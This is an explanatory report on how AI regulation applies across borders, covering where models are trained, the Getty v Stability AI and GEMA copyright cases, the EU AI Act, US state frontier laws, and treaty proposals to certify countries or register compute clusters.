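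Publishing a model's weights for anyone to download can count as placing it on the market, even if it is free. But the Commission cannot recall copies that people already have, and it would struggle to collect a fine from a developer with no customers or property in Europe. Companies that modify the model might not take over the developer's duties. According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, the Commission's July 2025 guidance treats them as providers only in certain cases. The suggested test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute, which is far more than fine-tuning usually needs.

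### Copyright and the place of training

Copyright law usually depends on where someone makes a copy. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions. Stability is an English company, and it conceded that the training data included at least some of Getty's works. But it had used a computing cluster from Amazon's cloud business. Near the end of the trial, Getty dropped its claim about copying during training because it had no evidence that any of the copying had happened in the United Kingdom.

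Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* describes how hard it was to prove where the training took place. Some of Stability's staff and contractors worked in Britain, so they might have copied pictures there. But Stability had kept few records, and its witnesses testified fairly convincingly that all the training took place on servers outside Britain. A British developer thus avoided a British rule by renting chips abroad, whether or not it chose them for that reason. It still faces a copyright suit from Getty in the United States, where most of the training took place.

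The remaining claim was that Stability had imported an "infringing copy" into Britain. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith ruled on it in November 2025, in the High Court case *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited*. She accepted that an electronic file could be an infringing copy, but only if it had contained a copy of the protected work at some point. She dismissed the claim because Stable Diffusion's weights held patterns learned from pictures and had never held the pictures themselves. Getty's lawyer had warned that developers could infringe copyright abroad and then import the results. The judge replied that Parliament could not have meant to cover a model that was not itself a copy.

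Getty did win part of its trade mark claim. The claim concerned pictures with Getty watermarks that the model generated for users in Britain, so it did not matter where the model was trained.

In *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), the High Court of Justice never decided whether training on copyright works without permission is lawful in Britain. Getty had abandoned that claim, and the judge insisted on recording this in an order of December 2025 so that nobody could later suggest she had ruled on it. The University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) concludes that companies can train abroad without UK copyright law applying to them.

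The same order gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". The Court of Appeal hearing was due in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

Even if Getty wins, a developer could still train a model abroad, keep the weights there and sell the service to British customers over the internet, which is how most people use the leading models. The trial judge found that downloading the model to a computer in Britain would count as importing it, but that using it through a website hosted abroad would not.

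A German court reached a different result the same month. GEMA, which collects royalties for musicians, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. According to Mondaq's *AI And Copyright*, the Munich court found that OpenAI's models contained the lyrics in a form they could reproduce. If a model contains a copy, copyright law can apply to that copy in the country where the model is available, so the place of training matters less. But this is much easier to prove for nine songs than for millions of photographs.

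The EU tried to make the place of training irrelevant by law. The AI Act requires providers to adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting owners' opt-outs from data mining. The European Commission's *Recital 106* says that providers selling in the EU should do this wherever the copying for training took place. MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025) describes the aim as preventing regulatory arbitrage, in which companies choose a location for its weaker rules.

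Whether this works is still disputed. In *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*, Quintais (2025) points to the conflict between copyright law, which applies where the copying happens, and the AI Act, which applies to any model on the EU market. The Act's binding article doesn't mention copying abroad, and a recital can explain a law but cannot create a binding duty by itself. If a developer lawfully mined European pictures in another country, a court would have to decide whether EU copyright law set any requirements for the developer's copyright policy to meet.

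Enforcement is also limited because, under the European Commission's *Recital 108*, officials check whether a provider has a policy and a summary, but don't check the training data work by work. If a company copied a photographer's pictures in Virginia, the Commission may therefore fine it for a missing policy, while the photographer may still have no copyright claim in Europe.

### American state laws

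California, New York and Illinois have laws that impose duties on the developer. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to anyone who has trained or started to train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting later fine-tuning, and does not specify where the training must take place. The main duties fall on developers that, together with their affiliates, have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish their safety plans, report serious incidents, and send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. This last duty covers some of what the EU Act leaves out.

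New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers frontier models that are developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. A model trained in Texas is therefore covered if its developer offers it to New Yorkers.

Moving a training run changes little under laws like these. OpenAI has trained at its site in Abilene, Texas, and is still a developer under California's definition. Moving its headquarters to Texas would probably not exempt it either, as long as it kept enough staff or customers in California for the state's courts to have authority over it. The laws are harder to apply to a foreign company with no ties to any of the three states, or to a company that trains through a separate foreign subsidiary, although counting affiliates' revenue makes it harder to pass off part of a large company as a small one.

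The US Supreme Court has allowed a law with a similar reach for farm products. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), it let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the pork eaten there comes from other states. Farmers could not avoid the rule by raising pigs in Iowa, but it did not apply to pork sold outside California. A court could treat a rule on AI developers differently, and Congress could override all three laws.

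These laws mostly require plans, reports and disclosure, so they give a large company little reason to leave. They haven't shown whether a state could enforce a limit on training against a developer determined to avoid it.

### Certifying countries

Governments acting together could cover developers who sell nothing to any one of them. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Trager, Harack and colleagues, proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. Members would agree on minimum standards for civilian AI, write them into their own laws and supervise their own developers. The organization would check whether each country was doing this well enough.

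Certified countries would enforce the scheme through trade. They would ban imports of goods made with AI in uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export chips and other inputs to those countries. Trager and colleagues suggest making both measures a condition of certification, so that a certified country that kept up this trade could lose its own certificate. A developer that moved to a country without rules would then have trouble getting chips and selling what it made with them.

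One model for the proposal is the Financial Action Task Force, which already publishes lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper, estimated that being put on the task force's "gray list" reduced the money flowing into a country by 7.6% of GDP on average. Even so, the *Global Shell Games* experiments found that many firms broke the task force's identification standards, so a country can pass a review without its companies changing much.

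The ban on imports is the weaker half of the proposal. A customs officer can't tell whether someone used an AI model to design a shirt or write a contract, let alone where the model was trained. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, faced the same problem. Its members stopped trading the restricted chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and later considered banning goods that were made with those chemicals but no longer contained them. In 1993 they decided this was not feasible. An AI import ban would work best against services and model files from known developers, and much less well against ordinary products.

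### Registering clusters

A later proposal puts the controls on the hardware. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organization in California, describes a coalition led by the United States and China that aims to halt the development of AI systems far more capable than people until it is safe to continue. Members would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22. They would also register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and let inspectors verify what the chips were doing.

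A cluster at the limit of 16 H100s would need almost five years to reach the limit of 10^24 operations, if each chip performed 400 trillion operations a second. One hidden cluster of that size could not break the ban in a useful time, so inspectors would mainly have to find larger clusters or groups of small ones working together.

The drawback of this system is its breadth. Sixteen H100s fill two ordinary servers, so the register would include universities, hospitals and many businesses that have never trained a large model. The ban would also stop runs a tenth of the size at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Trager and colleagues' scheme would burden ordinary users much less, because it lets each country decide how to supervise them.

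Verification differs in the same way. An international body that audits regulators can miss lax enforcement in a country with good laws, which was a weakness of the tax-reporting standard. Inspectors who count chips get firmer evidence, but they need access to private and perhaps military data centers and would have to find chips sold before the agreement began. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that new training methods could undermine their scheme and that governments don't yet have the political will to adopt it.

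### What a holdout can earn

Both schemes have to deal with countries that stay out. Suppose the excluded training is worth $1 billion a year, split equally among the countries that host it, and that exclusion from trade with members costs each of these countries $200 million a year.

| Countries outside | Each one's gain from hosting | Each one's loss from exclusion | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
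| 20 | $50 million | $200 million | Join |
| 10 | $100 million | $200 million | Join |
| 4 | $250 million | $200 million | Stay out |
| 1 | $1 billion | $200 million | Stay out |

Membership would grow quickly and then stall with about five countries outside. To bring in the last country, members would have to pay it to join or make exclusion cost it more than $1 billion. Cyprus was in a similar position after the bank treaties of 2009, when it signed few and gained deposits. In practice, exclusion may hurt more as more countries join, because the holdout has fewer trading partners. This would help the agreement only if members kept to the trade ban when it hurt their own exporters.

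A ban on chip exports limits what a country can gain from hosting AI training, since the country can't host a large run without chips. The ban works gradually on countries that already have chips. If frontier compute keeps growing fivefold a year, a cluster big enough for a frontier run today will be a fifth of the necessary size next year and one twenty-fifth the year after. The ban is less useful for keeping a country from a particular dangerous capability, because reaching it takes fewer chips over time.

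These measures work less well against a country that makes its own chips. China has about a tenth of the world's AI compute, a growing chip industry and a home market large enough to support its developers. If it refused to join an agreement, developers would have a large alternative place to train. If the United States stayed out, members would lose the supplier whose export rules they mostly rely on for enforcement. Smaller countries that stayed out would matter mainly if China or the United States supplied them with chips.

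### How regulators compete

Governments may not want to close these gaps. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025), in *AI regulation*, argue that governments use AI, privacy and intellectual property rules to promote their own national interests. Companies also act strategically, and sometimes try to capture the rules for their own benefit. A country might offer looser data-mining rules to attract developers, and a developer might then cite that offer when asking its own government for similar treatment.

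Lancieri and colleagues describe a trade-off between arbitrage and fragmentation. If rules depend on where training happens, companies can move to the country with the weakest rules. If every country applies its own rules to whatever people sell there, companies can't avoid them by moving, but a developer may face dozens of conflicting requirements. It could build different versions for different markets or not sell in some countries. The EU Act and the state laws are meant to prevent arbitrage, even though this causes some fragmentation.

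Countries with similar interests may form clubs with common rules, as Trager and colleagues hope. Lancieri and colleagues expect countries' differing interests and the high stakes to work against this and push them toward isolation. The past cases they cite from competition, privacy, intellectual property and cloud computing make their argument plausible, but can't show how strong the pressure toward clubs or isolation will be for AI. The five-country chip licenses already look like a club in one respect, because BIS considers how much a government cooperates before it approves a sale.

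### Where governments stood in late 2026

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a meeting due by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before a November trip to Shenzhen that its aims include preventing misunderstandings, comparing ways to test advanced models and setting up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

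These aims don't include a limit on training, a register of large clusters or a promise to turn away another country's developers. Talks about testing could still help later, because countries would have to agree on what counts as an adequate test before they could certify each other.

Bessent said President Trump and President Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions, the one agreement reported from their meeting. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this. The agreement would not affect where anyone trains a model.

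At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. The United States is therefore unlikely to join either treaty scheme for now. But the Trump administration has extended its own controls to foreign data centers, so it seems to object more to shared authority than to rules that apply abroad.

Some American politicians want to go much further. In November, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called on Congress to urgently pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, VOA reports. Like any federal rule, a pause would make relocation pointless only if it covered American companies and their subsidiaries wherever they trained. Even then, Chinese developers could continue development.
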